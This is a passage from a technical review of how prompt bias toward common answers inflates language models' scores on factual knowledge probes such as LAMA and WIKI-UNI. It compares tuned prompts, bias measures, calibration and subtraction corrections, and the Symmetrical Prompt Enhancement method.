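Fitted prompts get more hard facts right overall, but they can also miss answers that a plainer prompt brings out. In the instrument relation, where AutoPrompt nearly always produces "piano", the hand-written prompt got 7.5% of the hard facts right, AutoPrompt 0.8% and OptiPrompt 1.4%. In the "member of" relation, the figures were 34.9%, 19.8% and 14.0%, in the same order. When asked for the continent of Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, BERT-base answered "Europe" with the LPAQA prompt but "Antarctica" with AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt.

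### Fitted prompts on balanced answers

Another way to test a fitted prompt is to use it on facts whose answers are not skewed. Newman, Choubey and Rajani did this with WIKI-UNI in *P-Adapters* (2021). They wanted a model to give the same answer however a user worded the question. A P-Adapter is a small network that turns the vectors of a user's prompt into new ones for the model, which itself stays unchanged.

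They compared two such adapters with plain prompts and with a system that receives the relation as an extra input and uses one prompt tuned for that relation. All were fitted to training facts similar to those in LAMA. The table gives the results for BERT-base.

| Method | LAMA | WIKI-UNI | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 15.7% | 6.9% | 8.8 | 56% |
| Adapter that rewrites every vector | 25.8% | 7.8% | 18.0 | 70% |
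| Adapter that adds vectors in front | 42.5% | 19.3% | 23.2 | 55% |
| One tuned prompt per relation | 49.6% | 23.8% | 25.8 | 52% |

One tuned prompt per relation beats plain prompts by 33.9 points on LAMA but by only 16.9 on WIKI-UNI. Losing half of this lead suggests that tuned prompts depend heavily on skewed answers. But the tuned prompt's score falls by a slightly smaller proportion than the plain prompts' score, and both could halve simply if WIKI-UNI's subjects are more obscure. Defaulting to one answer can't explain the remaining 16.9-point lead, since the five most common answers together cover only 7.8% of WIKI-UNI.

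The plain prompts are a weak baseline, however. Their score is an average over dozens of wordings per relation, including mined and automatically paraphrased ones, and some of these produced answers such as "She" for the capital of Iraq. Part of the remaining advantage may come from getting the model to give the right type of answer. BERT-large allows a stricter comparison. Using LAMA's own templates, Cao and colleagues measured its accuracy at 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Newman and colleagues obtained 51.0% and 25.8% with one tuned prompt per relation. The advantage of tuning is therefore 20.6 points on LAMA but 9.3 on WIKI-UNI, although the two experiments may differ in other details.

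Cao and colleagues argued that the subject has little influence, because a model's probabilities look much the same with and without it. Newman and colleagues disagree, at least about the answer that ranks first. When they restored the original vectors of the subject's name in their adapter that rewrites every vector, its score on LAMA rose by 13 points. Restoring only the marker for the blank made little difference. Both findings can be true, because adding the subject can change which of two leading candidates ranks first while leaving thousands of unlikely words in nearly the same order.

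Comparing the two adapters on LAMA and WIKI-UNI also shows how much of their gains depends on common answers. The adapter that alters the subject's vectors beats plain prompts by 10.1 points on LAMA but by only 0.9 on WIKI-UNI. The one that leaves them intact beats plain prompts by 26.8 points on LAMA and 12.4 on WIKI-UNI. This remaining gain makes it unlikely that fitted prompts learn only common answers, although the subject's name can help through its spelling as well as through stored facts.

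### Many prompts give chance more tries

A different prompt may work best for each fact. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated a best-prompt oracle, which counts a fact as known if any available prompt draws out the correct object. BERT-base scored between 47.9% and 52.6% on this measure, depending on the set of prompts. No user could obtain this score in practice, because choosing the right prompt for each fact requires knowing the answer.

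Prompts that give different answers can raise the oracle score even when the model has no evidence about any subject. In the genre relation, a prompt that always produces "jazz" scores 70%. Adding a second prompt that always produces "opera" and a third that always produces "blues" raises the oracle score to 76%. With eleven such prompts, it reaches 100%. Across LAMA, the five most common answers of each relation cover 48.0% of the facts, so five constant prompts per relation would match the lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range.

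The prompts did more than draw out a few constant answers for each relation. When every distinct answer has equal weight, giving one constant answer per relation scores 2.2%, so giving five could score at most 11%. The oracle scored 34.1% to 38.0% on this measure. A tester could estimate how much luck contributes by counting how often at least one of the 40 prompts draws out the correct answer for a different subject in the same relation.

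*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) searches for a separate prompt for each fact. The search starts from a question and adjusts it to make the correct answer more probable, with a penalty for changing the question's meaning. The fact counts as known if the search succeeds. Even with this penalty, the search is aimed at the correct answer, so a success would be stronger evidence that the model knows the fact if the same search failed when aimed at a common wrong answer.

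### Tuned prompts for current models

Recent studies usually tune prompts for whole benchmarks instead of single relations. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) use tuned vectors to help models that may know an answer but fail to give it in the required format. Erkan explains in a blog post of the same title that they train only ten vectors for about 80 steps on the benchmark's training questions. OptiPrompt used about 500 steps for each relation.

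They also check what the vectors learn. One measure records whether the model follows the format, and another records whether it has the right answer regardless of format. During tuning, the first rises to 90–100% while the second stays flat. This is a useful control, since a prompt that had learned default answers that are often correct should raise the second measure too. It is less informative for benchmarks where no answer is especially common, because a default answer would rarely be correct there. The post doesn't mention a test on an untrained network.

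In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby (2025) measures how accessible an ability is by how many tuned vectors a model needs to reach a given performance. As a check, he tuned vectors for ordinary next-word prediction, which the small models he tested had already been trained on extensively, and found almost no improvement. He warns that the vectors can help just by adapting a model to data that differ from its training text. A dataset in which some answers are unusually common is one such case. A few vectors might then be enough because those answers are easy to learn as a default, not because the knowledge is accessible.

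Tuning also affects comparisons between models. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) tuned instructions separately for five 2024 models on eight tasks. The models' rankings before and after tuning had an average correlation of only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order. The study did not control for what the instructions had learned. This matters more if someone reads the new ranking as a ranking of knowledge than if they use it to choose a model for an application, which was the study's purpose, because a company can benefit from a default that suits its data.

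Some common safeguards don't rule out prompts that favour common answers. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) keeps test questions out of tuning, as AutoPrompt's developers did, but training and test questions can still share common answers. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a system that drifted towards putting the reference answer into the prompt, and adds a check for overlapping text. AutoPrompt's "acid" would pass that kind of check. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moves tuned prompts between models, and one prompt improved the performance of all seven other models. Such a result shows that a prompt isn't specific to the model it was tuned on, but a prompt that favours a common answer could also work on several models.

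A random network is of little use for testing written instructions, because it can't follow them. Researchers can instead shuffle the answers among the subjects of the training facts and tune a second prompt on the shuffled facts. Shuffling preserves how common each answer is but breaks its connection with the subject. If both prompts score about the same on real test facts, tuning on the real training facts probably added little beyond the right type of answer and a preference for common ones.

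## How strongly does a prompt favour an answer before a subject is named, and can that be subtracted?

A tester can find out what a prompt favours by leaving out the subject. For "was born in", the tester puts a blank on each side and records the probability of each word in the second blank. The query names no person, so these probabilities reflect only the wording and the model's general expectations about birthplaces. Xu and colleagues found that BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90% in LAMA's religion template when no subject is named.

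Cao and colleagues used prompt-only queries to support their claim that the subject has little influence. They compared the prompt-only probabilities with the model's answers on WIKI-UNI, where the correct answers are balanced and so can't explain a match with the prompt's preferences. In more than half of the relations, BERT-large's answers had a correlation above 0.6 with the prompt-only probabilities, whether the prompts were hand-written, mined or made by AutoPrompt. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", because the prompt narrows the choice and the subject only guides it. Where the correlation was low, it was mainly because the subject indicated what type of answer belonged in the blank.

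A prompt can also score well because the answers it favours before a subject is named match the dataset's answers. For the work location relation, the hand-written prompt "used to work in" scored 11.0% on LAMA, while "was born in" scored 40.3%, even though it describes a birthplace. Without a subject, the answer probabilities for "was born in" were much closer to LAMA's distribution of answers. The KL divergence from that distribution, which is zero for identical distributions, was 2.21 for "was born in" and 19.07 for "used to work in". Some of the gain may come from getting a place name, since "used to work in" can also be followed by a field such as advertising.

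### Three measures of prompt bias

Xu and colleagues measure how far the prompt-only distribution P is from the uniform distribution U, which gives every candidate the same probability. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, U) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(U ‖ M), where M = ½(P + U) and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/M(y)].

The result is 0 for a perfectly even prompt and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms (1 with base-2 logarithms). For the BERT models, hand-written and LPAQA prompts had similar values, while AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt had higher ones, up to 0.6. RoBERTa-large stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 with every kind of prompt.

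Wang, Lu and colleagues, in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, use entropy instead. They take the ten highest-ranked answers to the prompt-only query, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculate

H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i), for i from 1 to 10.

A lower value means a stronger bias. The paper's formula uses base-2 logarithms, but the stated maximum of about 2.305 fits natural logarithms. Hand-written prompts averaged 2.08, AutoPrompt averaged 1.90, and P-tuning, which adjusts vectors as OptiPrompt does, averaged 1.75. These values correspond to an even choice among about 8.0, 6.7 and 5.8 answers, respectively.

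The two measures can disagree, as three invented distributions over 150 candidates show.

| Prompt-only distribution | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Entropy of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 candidates equally probable | 0 | 2.30 |
| Ten candidates at 10% each, the rest at 0 | 0.57 | 2.30 |
| One candidate at 90%, the rest sharing 10% | 0.51 | 0.05 |

The entropy doesn't reflect the bias in the second row because it leaves out every answer ranked below tenth. The divergence is about the same for the last two rows, although only the last has a single dominant answer.

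Neither measure shows whether the favoured answer is ever correct. Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *UniArk*, therefore calculate a hit rate with the subject masked. If f is the top answer to the prompt-only query and a relation has n facts with correct objects o₁ to oₙ, then

hit rate = (number of facts with oᵢ = f) / n.

For BERT-large on LAMA, the hit rate was 4.2% with hand-written prompts, 15.9% with P-tuning, and 13.1% after fine-tuning the whole model on training facts. But a low hit rate doesn't mean a prompt is unbiased. The religion template strongly favours "Christian", yet its hit rate is close to zero because nearly all of LAMA's answers for that relation are nouns such as "Islam". This preference adds almost nothing to the model's score and can only hide other answers.

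Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT-base, always giving the prompt's favourite answer. On LAMA, this answer was correct 5.23% of the time with hand-written prompts, 6.36% with LPAQA, 13.52% with AutoPrompt and 16.47% with OptiPrompt. The last figure is close to the 16.6% that OptiPrompt scored with an untrained network. On WIKI-UNI, no favourite scored above 1.72%.

They describe the 16.47% as inflation of OptiPrompt's score, but the model may know some of the facts it counts. The figure also leaves out lucky guesses other than the favourite, such as when a vague clue in the subject's name moves the model to its second favourite answer and that happens to be correct.

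### Subtracting the prompt's contribution

To correct for the bias, Xu and colleagues run the model once on the full prompt and once on the prompt-only query. Each run produces a vector V at the blank, the model's internal state just before the output layer turns it into scores for words. They subtract one from the other:

V(corrected) = V(prompt with subject) − V(prompt alone).

The output layer then scores the corrected vector as usual, and the highest-scoring candidate of the right type is the answer.

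The output layer scores a token by multiplying the state by the token's vector, so subtracting the states has nearly the same effect as subtracting the scores. Because the scores act as logarithms of probabilities, this amounts to dividing the probability with the subject by the probability without it. In the earlier example, the same division put the rarer, correct answer B ahead of the common answer A. BERT's output layer also adds a fixed amount to each token's score, which the subtraction doesn't remove, so part of the preference can remain.

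Llama 2, a 2023 model that predicts the next word, has no marker for a missing word, so Xu and colleagues put "N/A" in place of the subject. They also reworded some prompts so that the blank came last. When an answer had several tokens, they repeated the subtraction at each token, adding the tokens generated so far to the prompt-only query.

| Model and prompts | LAMA | LAMA, corrected | WIKI-UNI | WIKI-UNI, corrected |
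|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, hand-written | 37.1% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| BERT-base, LPAQA | 38.1% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 24.3% |
| BERT-base, AutoPrompt | 43.9% | 33.4% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| BERT-base, OptiPrompt | 49.7% | 34.1% | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, hand-written | 51.9% | 48.4% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, LPAQA | 49.2% | 48.0% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

After the correction, every score falls on LAMA and rises on WIKI-UNI. OptiPrompt's lead over hand-written prompts on LAMA shrinks from 12.6 points to 1.7, which suggests that most of the lead came from favouring common answers. With BERT-large, however, OptiPrompt still leads by 6.4 points, so it probably also draws out some more knowledge from that model.

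The gains on WIKI-UNI are good evidence of masking, because favouring any one answer helps very little there. Besides changing "Christian" to "Muslim" for Albanians, the correction changed the ice hockey player Tuukka Rask's position from "forward" to "goaltender" and iChat's developer from "Intel" to "Apple". Some gains may come from grammar instead. For Afghanistan, the answer changed from "Christian" to "Islam", a noun that doesn't fit the template. The prompt's preference for adjectives had made "Islam" less likely, and the subtraction removed that preference too.

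### What happens without the favoured answers?

Xu and colleagues attribute the losses on LAMA to lucky guesses that the correction removed. They found that for AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, up to about 90% of the newly wrong answers were on facts whose correct object the prompt favoured. This is weak evidence of guessing, because the subtraction lowers the scores of exactly those objects and would produce the same pattern even if the model had known every one of the facts.

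They also removed all facts whose correct object was among the k answers that the prompt favoured most, with k rising from 1 to 32. On LAMA, the correction lowered scores when k was small but raised them as k grew, by up to 10.8 points at k = 32 with LPAQA prompts. On WIKI-UNI with hand-written prompts, the uncorrected score fell from 20.0% to 14.5%, while the corrected score hardly changed, so the gain grew from about 4 points to 8.

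The filter removes the facts that the correction is most likely to harm, so a change from loss to gain is unsurprising. At k = 32, it leaves only 47% of LAMA's facts for hand-written prompts and 35% for OptiPrompt. The size of the gain is more informative than the change in direction, because if BERT-base had no evidence about the remaining subjects, the correction would mostly replace one wrong answer with another. A gain of 8 points on WIKI-UNI means that the subtraction moved the correct answer into first place for at least 8% of the remaining facts. Most of these are probably cases of masking, though grammar and chance may account for some.

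### Adjusting the probabilities instead

A tester who can't see a model's internal state can still correct its output probabilities. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) developed a method for this, called contextual calibration, for GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an online interface. The method replaces the input with text that should carry no information, such as "N/A". When "N/A" replaced the review in a prompt for classifying reviews, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% and "Negative" the rest, although "N/A" is neither.

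Let p be the probabilities for the real input and p_cf those for the content-free one. The corrected scores are

q = softmax(Wp + b), where W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0.

W is a diagonal matrix with an entry of 1/p_cf for each answer, so the formula divides each answer's probability by its content-free probability. Softmax then rescales the results without changing their order. For LAMA, the content-free query is the template with its subject replaced by a placeholder, as in "N/A was born in".

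Zhao and colleagues found that subtracting p_cf from p works better than dividing by it when the model can choose from its whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Adding an irrelevant word C to the example with A and B suggests why. If C's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.002, dividing gives it a score of 20, even though its probability has risen by only 0.0019.

| Answer | Prompt alone | With subject | Divided | Subtracted |
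|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.7 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.34 | 6.9 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 20 | 0.002 |

Division ranks C first, but among 50,000 tokens a few are likely to rise twentyfold by chance. Xu and colleagues subtract vectors, but their method behaves like the division column. They reduce the risk of a chance result by considering only candidates of the right type.

On LAMA, contextual calibration raised the score of the largest GPT-3 from 23.5% to 30.1%, whereas the correction by Xu and colleagues lowered every LAMA score. The two tests used different models and different sets of candidate answers. GPT-3 could answer with any token, so calibration could also remove preferences for words of the wrong type. When the prompt included one example fact, the score was 48.9% without calibration and 49.0% with it, and with four or eight examples calibration lowered the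 score slightly. Examples already show the model what type of answer to give, which probably leaves less for calibration to fix.

However, examples add their own bias. With four example facts in the prompt, half of the answers from a smaller GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers, though the correct answer was among those four only a quarter of the time. A prompt-only query can detect this bias only if it includes the examples.

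### Training the preference away

Other methods change the prompt or the model so that the prompt-only query spreads probability evenly across answers. Wang and colleagues first tried rebalancing the facts used to tune P-tuning prompts, cutting the number of facts for each of the two most common answers to match the third. Entropy rose from 1.75 to 1.92, and P@1 fell from 49.4% to 48.8%.

The MeCoD method keeps all the facts and adds two goals to the tuning. One rewards high entropy when the subject is missing. The other moves the model's internal state at the blank towards the vector of the correct answer and away from the vectors of favoured wrong answers. With BERT-base, entropy rose to 2.14 and P@1 on LAMA rose to 50.4%.

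Yang and colleagues also reward the model for spreading probability evenly across answers when the prompt names no subject, but they tune adapters, small trainable layers inside the model. BERT-large's hit rate with the subject masked fell from 12.8% to 0.04%. Its F1 score on LAMA, which counts both wrong and missed answers, stayed at 32.1%.

It is odd that removing the preference this way doesn't lower the score on LAMA, while subtracting it from OptiPrompt lowers the score by 15.6 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model can no longer guess from the template alone. But the training rewards even predictions only when the subject is a blank, so the model could learn to spread its answers in that case and still answer "French" for every real person it has learned nothing about. One could test this by asking the model about invented names. If its answers still concentrate on a few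 languages, the training has changed the measurement without removing the preference.

The method shows some sign of a real benefit on differently worded prompts that weren't used in training, where the F1 score rose from 24.7% to 28.0%. Most of this gain came from averaging the model's answers over versions of the prompt that begin "It is true that" and "It is false that". Evening out the prompt-only distribution, another part of the method, contributed about one point.

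### Does the correction throw away good guesses?

Preferring a common answer can be reasonable. By Bayes' rule, the most accurate guesser multiplies the evidence about the subject by the prior, which is the share of subjects for which each answer is correct. Removing the prior discards correct guesses, so the losses on LAMA may show a model becoming less accurate. Outside knowledge probes, *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (2023) tested ten models on 13 datasets and found that existing calibration methods did not improve the choice of answers on most of the datasets.

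This is a good reason not to correct a model that people use for answers. But a probe is meant to measure what the model has learned about each subject, not how well it guesses. The two models in the earlier example both scored 70% by always answering A, although one had no evidence and the other had evidence that always favoured the right answer tenfold. After the correction, the first model favours neither answer and would score about 50% by choosing at random, while the second scores 100%.

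*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) expresses the difference as an amount of information. The paper is about models that fail to report a value stated in their own prompt, but its formula also fits a probe. Let p̃ be the probability of the correct answer without the evidence. To reach probability p, the model needs at least

p ln(p/p̃) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p̃)]

nats of information, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Reaching 0.90 takes 2.4 nats from a starting point of 0.05 but only 0.04 from 0.80. The model is equally confident in both cases, but in the second the subject's name may have contributed almost nothing.

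The correction can also remove a common answer that the model knows, so the corrected score isn't a pure measure of knowledge. If the prompt gives "Christian" a probability of 90% before a subject is named, naming one can raise it by a factor of 1.11 at most, while a rare religion that rises from 0.01% to 0.02% doubles. Dividing each answer's new probability by its original one would rank the rare religion first, even if the model were almost certain that "Christian" was correct. The 15.6 points that OptiPrompt loses on LAMA therefore probably include some known facts as well as lucky guesses, and Xu and colleagues' results don't separate the two.

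A tester can report the preference itself instead of choosing between the two scores. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) does this for yes-or-no questions. It finds that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models still have extreme preferences for one answer, some for "yes" and others for "no".

### Is a masked subject neutral?

All these corrections assume that a blank or "N/A" doesn't favour any answer. Zhao and colleagues' own tests show that the choice of placeholder matters. On a news classification task, GPT-3 scored 48.5% without calibration, 57.3% when calibrated with "abc" and 64.5% with "N/A". *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes how "N/A" can itself bias the model when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. With "N/A" in place of both sentences, the model leans towards "entailment",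 probably because the two texts are identical.

A blank can also be unlike anything the model normally receives. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that removing parts of an input can push a model towards a particular answer. Their example is an image classifier that changes its diagnosis from "tumor" to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of a brain scan, although the tumour is still visible. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions with some words replaced, and recommend a separate correction for each proportion of missing input. That proportion can be large in a short probe prompt, where the subject may be half of the text.

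Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found that a poor reference can do considerable harm. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, contextual calibration raised accuracy by 6.6 to 11.8 points on four sets of yes-or-no questions, but lowered it by 9.5 to 14.0 points on the four-option questions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Each option was correct equally often, so the loss can't come from removing a useful prior. The model's answers also became much less evenly spread over the options, so the calibration had apparently added a bias where there had been little. With the instruction-tuned version, the loss on MMLU was at most 1.7 points.

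*How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) studies a different task, ranking documents, but states the general condition that a baseline must be independent of what the tester wants to measure. Otherwise, subtracting it may remove useful signal.

Several methods avoid a single placeholder. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the test data, which resemble real input but make no sense as a sentence. Zhou and colleagues average the model's probabilities over M real inputs:

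p(y | prompt) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | xᵢ, prompt).

In a knowledge probe, the reference would then be the average over real subjects instead of a blank. This is a problem when the dataset is skewed. If 70% of the musicians play jazz, a model that knows this about each of them will also have a high average for "jazz", and the correction will treat that knowledge as bias. Bhatt and Ivanova therefore take the average over about 100 questions in which every answer is correct equally often. Unlike a prompt-only query, their method needs the correct answers to those questions. It changed the base model's accuracy on MMLU by less than one point. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) instead treats the prior as an unknown and infers it from the model's outputs. It reports stable results on synthetic data and on a benchmark of social bias.

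Whatever reference a tester uses, they have to measure it again for each prompt and model. Bhatt and Ivanova reused corrections under new conditions and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. Only about 10% of transfers to another prompt or another model succeeded, as did only 22% of transfers to another dataset.

Subtraction also doesn't remove every effect of wording. In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) asked BERT-large which languages people speak, using several prompts with the same meaning. Its score ranged from 3.9% to 65.4% depending on the prompt. They call this "prompt preference bias", by which they mean how well a wording suits the model's training text, not which answer the wording favours.

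### When stable answers are a sign of bias

Consistent answers to reworded questions can mislead testers, who often take them as a good sign. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021) show why in *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* They built BioLAMA, a probe with 49,000 biomedical facts, and tested BERT and two models trained on biomedical text. For each relation, they calculated the correlation between the probability of each answer when the prompt named no subject and how often the model gave that answer when the prompt did name one. The correlations were above 0.6 for the language models and lower for a search system that looks up answers in research articles.

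Sung and colleagues also made ten versions of the test by replacing each subject with a synonym, such as "joint inflammation" for "arthritis". BERT's scores varied least across the versions, but it also had the strongest prompt bias, and they conclude that this bias explains the stability better than an ability to recognise synonyms. A model that answers "pain" for every disease will give the same answer for "arthritis" and "joint inflammation". BERT's low scores may also explain the small variation. With hand-written prompts, the correct answer was among its top five for only 3.1% of the facts, which leaves little room for the score to vary.

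The biomedical models had the same tendency. Sung and colleagues list the answers that the best one, Bio-LM, gave when asked for the symptoms of four rare conditions. Its first answer was always "pain" or "headache", which was correct for two of the four. In two of BioLAMA's three sources, always giving the most common answer scored higher than every language model.

A tester can make stability more informative by replacing "arthritis" with an unrelated disease as well as with a synonym. If the answer stays the same about as often in both cases, its stability doesn't show whether the model recognises the synonym.

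## How does comparing word frequencies with an oracle expose the bias?

If a probing method favours common answers, its answers should on average be more common words than the correct ones. Li and colleagues tested this on BERT by comparing the word frequencies of several methods' answers with those of an "oracle" that always answers correctly. Unlike a prompt-only query, this comparison needs only the answers, not the model's probabilities. They also proposed Symmetrical Prompt Enhancement (SPE), which queries the model about each fact in both directions. Its answers were closer in frequency to the oracle's than those of most other methods.

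### The comparison

Li and colleagues first picked 12 of LAMA's 41 relations in which they expected common answers to cause errors, and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Relations | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| R1, scope | Field of work | A broader term, such as "music" for "opera" |
| R2, entity type | Place of birth, place of death, work location, country of citizenship, country of origin, original language of a film or TV show, language spoken | An answer of the right type that appears near the subject in text, such as the city where a person studied |
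| R3, label distribution | Continent, religion, position played, native language | The most common answer in the training facts |

The frequency comparison covers the eight relations in R1 and R2. It uses the base-10 logarithm of the word frequency of each method's top answer for every fact. It averages these values for each method and compares the averages with the same average for the oracle.

The frequencies come from the software library wordfreq. Its developer, Luminoso, says it combines eight kinds of text, including Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, books, Twitter and Reddit. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, so the frequencies only approximate how often each word appeared in BERT's training data.

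SPE answered with less common words than most other methods did, including P-tuning, the closest comparison because SPE builds on it. The frequencies of SPE's answers were also generally closer to the oracle's. The poster for *Symmetrical Prompt Enhancement for Fact Probing* (Li, Che and colleagues) presents this as its first finding about reducing misleading associations.

The continent relation shows why R3 needs a different measure. In its training facts, the answer is "Antarctica" 95.6% of the time and "Oceania" 0.4%. When asked for the continent of the Marshall Islands, P-tuning answered "Antarctica" and ranked the correct "Oceania" fourth. Comparing word frequencies could miss this bias because "Antarctica" is a fairly rare word, so for R3 Li and colleagues counted how often each method gave the most common training answer. SPE did so less often than the other methods in most of the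 four relations. It still got the Marshall Islands wrong, ranking "Asia" first and "Oceania" second.

### What "oracle" means here

Li and colleagues don't define their oracle, but they conclude from the comparison that the correct answers have lower frequencies. That makes sense only if the oracle's answers are the correct ones. Other papers use "oracle" to mean different things.

| Term | Paper that calls it an oracle | What it does | P@1 on LAMA |
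|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-answer oracle | Li and colleagues | Gives the correct object for every fact | 100% |
| Majority baseline | Dufter and colleagues | Always gives the relation's most frequent correct object | 22.0% |
| Best-prompt oracle | Jiang and colleagues | Counts a fact as known if any of several prompts draws out the correct object | 47.9–52.6% (BERT-base) |

Confusing the gold-answer oracle with the majority baseline could reverse the result. In the relation where jazz is correct for 70 of 100 musicians, suppose that "jazz" has a log frequency of −4.5 and every other genre −5.5. The gold-answer oracle averages −4.8 and the majority baseline −4.5. A model that always answers "jazz" is 0.3 above the gold-answer oracle, which reveals its bias. Its difference from the majority baseline is zero, so by that comparison it would seem unbiased.

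The gold-answer oracle also depends on which answers the dataset counts as correct. LAMA accepts only "opera" as Richard Wagner's field of work, so "music" counts as an error even though it is true.

### Wagner and the limits of word frequency

In the Wagner example, P-tuning gave "music" and SPE gave "opera".

| Word | Log frequency | Frequency relative to "opera" | Rank, P-tuning | Rank, SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
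| music | −3.48 | 17.8 | 1 | 2 |
| history | −3.61 | 13.2 | 2 | Below 5 |
| philosophy | −4.51 | 1.7 | Below 5 | 3 |
| psychology | −4.69 | 1.1 | 3 | Below 5 |
| opera | −4.73 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

"Music" is about 17 times more common than "opera", so a preference for common words could explain why "music" came first, and could also explain the rank of "history". But P-tuning ranked "psychology" above "opera" too, even though "psychology" is hardly more common.

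The Indian film *Baaz* is a less convincing example. Its original language is Hindi, but P-tuning answered "Turkish". Li and colleagues write that the non-Indian languages P-tuning suggested are at least ten times as frequent as the Indian ones. That is true of English and French, but by their own figures (−4.71 for "Turkish" and −5.18 for "Hindi"), "Turkish" is only about three times as frequent as "Hindi". "English" is eight times as common as "Turkish" but came second, so word frequency alone can't explain the answer.

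Other errors seem to come from the training text about the subject. P-tuning gave Belgium as the country of the Brazilian racing driver Rubens Barrichello, and ranked Brazil fifteenth. Li and colleagues point out that his Wikipedia page lists several countries where he raced. If that page misled the model, the error comes from a false association with Barrichello rather than a general preference for common words.

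To look beyond the top answer, they calculated a rank-weighted frequency for each method's top M answers:

RWF = Σ (1/n) log₁₀ WordFreq(cₙ), for n from 1 to M,

where cₙ is the answer in place n. The first answer gets full weight, the second half and the third a third. For the top three answers about Wagner, P-tuning gets −3.48 − 3.61/2 − 4.69/3 = −6.85, and SPE gets −4.73 − 3.48/2 − 4.51/3 = −7.97. Li and colleagues used M = 10 and found lower values for SPE than for the other methods, particularly P-tuning, in most relations.

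They treat a lower value as better, but the formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a method that listed ten rare, wrong words would do very well on it. Comparing a method's average with the oracle's is safer because it also shows when the method's answers are too rare.

### How SPE scores an answer

SPE uses nine tuned vectors for each relation: three before the subject, three between the subject and the object, and three after the object. BERT stays unchanged. To find where Luxembourg is, SPE first fills in "Luxembourg" as the subject, and BERT predicts possible objects, such as Germany, France and Europe. SPE then puts each one in the object's place, blanks out the subject and records the probability that BERT gives to "Luxembourg". In words, the first query is "Luxembourg is located in ___" and one of the later ones is "___ is located in Europe".

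For a subject s and a candidate object o, the score is

score(o) = log p(o | s) + λ log p(s | o).

The number λ sets the weight of the reverse query. Li and colleagues chose 0.8 on separate development data and found that most values above 0.4 worked reasonably well. SPE scores the 15 objects that rank highest in the first query and returns the one with the best score.

Training also rewards the vectors for predicting both the object and the subject, which probably makes it harder for them to settle on a default answer. In Jiang and colleagues' figures, an average LAMA relation has 768 different subjects among its 830 facts, but only 151 different objects. Favouring one object can therefore get many facts right, but favouring one subject would get almost none.

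### Why the reverse query works against common answers

The reverse query helps rarer answers because a common object fits many subjects. "Music" fits thousands of people, so it gives little reason to expect Wagner in particular. Each person is more likely given "opera" because it fits fewer people.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. It states that p(s | o) = p(o | s) × p(s) / p(o), where p(o) is the object's probability before the prompt names a subject. Substituting this into the score gives

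score(o) = (1 + λ) log p(o | s) − λ log p(o) + λ log p(s).

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The middle term penalises objects that were already probable without the subject. Here are the scores for the earlier example of a common wrong answer A and a rarer correct answer B, with λ = 0.8, natural logarithms and the last term left out.

| Answer | Prompt alone | With subject | SPE score |
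|---|---|---|---|
| A (common, wrong) | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.89 |
| B (rarer, correct) | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

For B, the calculation is 1.8 × ln 0.345 − 0.8 × ln 0.05 = 0.48. B now ranks first, although A is still the more probable answer to the first query.

SPE doesn't remove the prompt's preference completely. If f(o) is the factor by which the subject's name multiplies an object's weight, the score can also be written as

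score(o) = log p(o) + (1 + λ) log f(o) + a constant.

SPE keeps the prompt's preference at full weight and counts the evidence about the subject 1.8 times. In ordinary ranking, B beats A only if the evidence favours B by more than 16 to one. With SPE, 4.7 to one is enough. If the tester divides by the prompt-only probabilities, B wins with any evidence in its favour.

This compromise protects common answers that the model knows. In the earlier religion example, division ranked a rare religion that rose from 0.01% to 0.02% above "Christian". If "Christian" rises from 90% to 99%, SPE scores it 0.07 and the rare religion −7.96. But some masking remains, since B would still lose to A if the evidence favoured B by only three to one.

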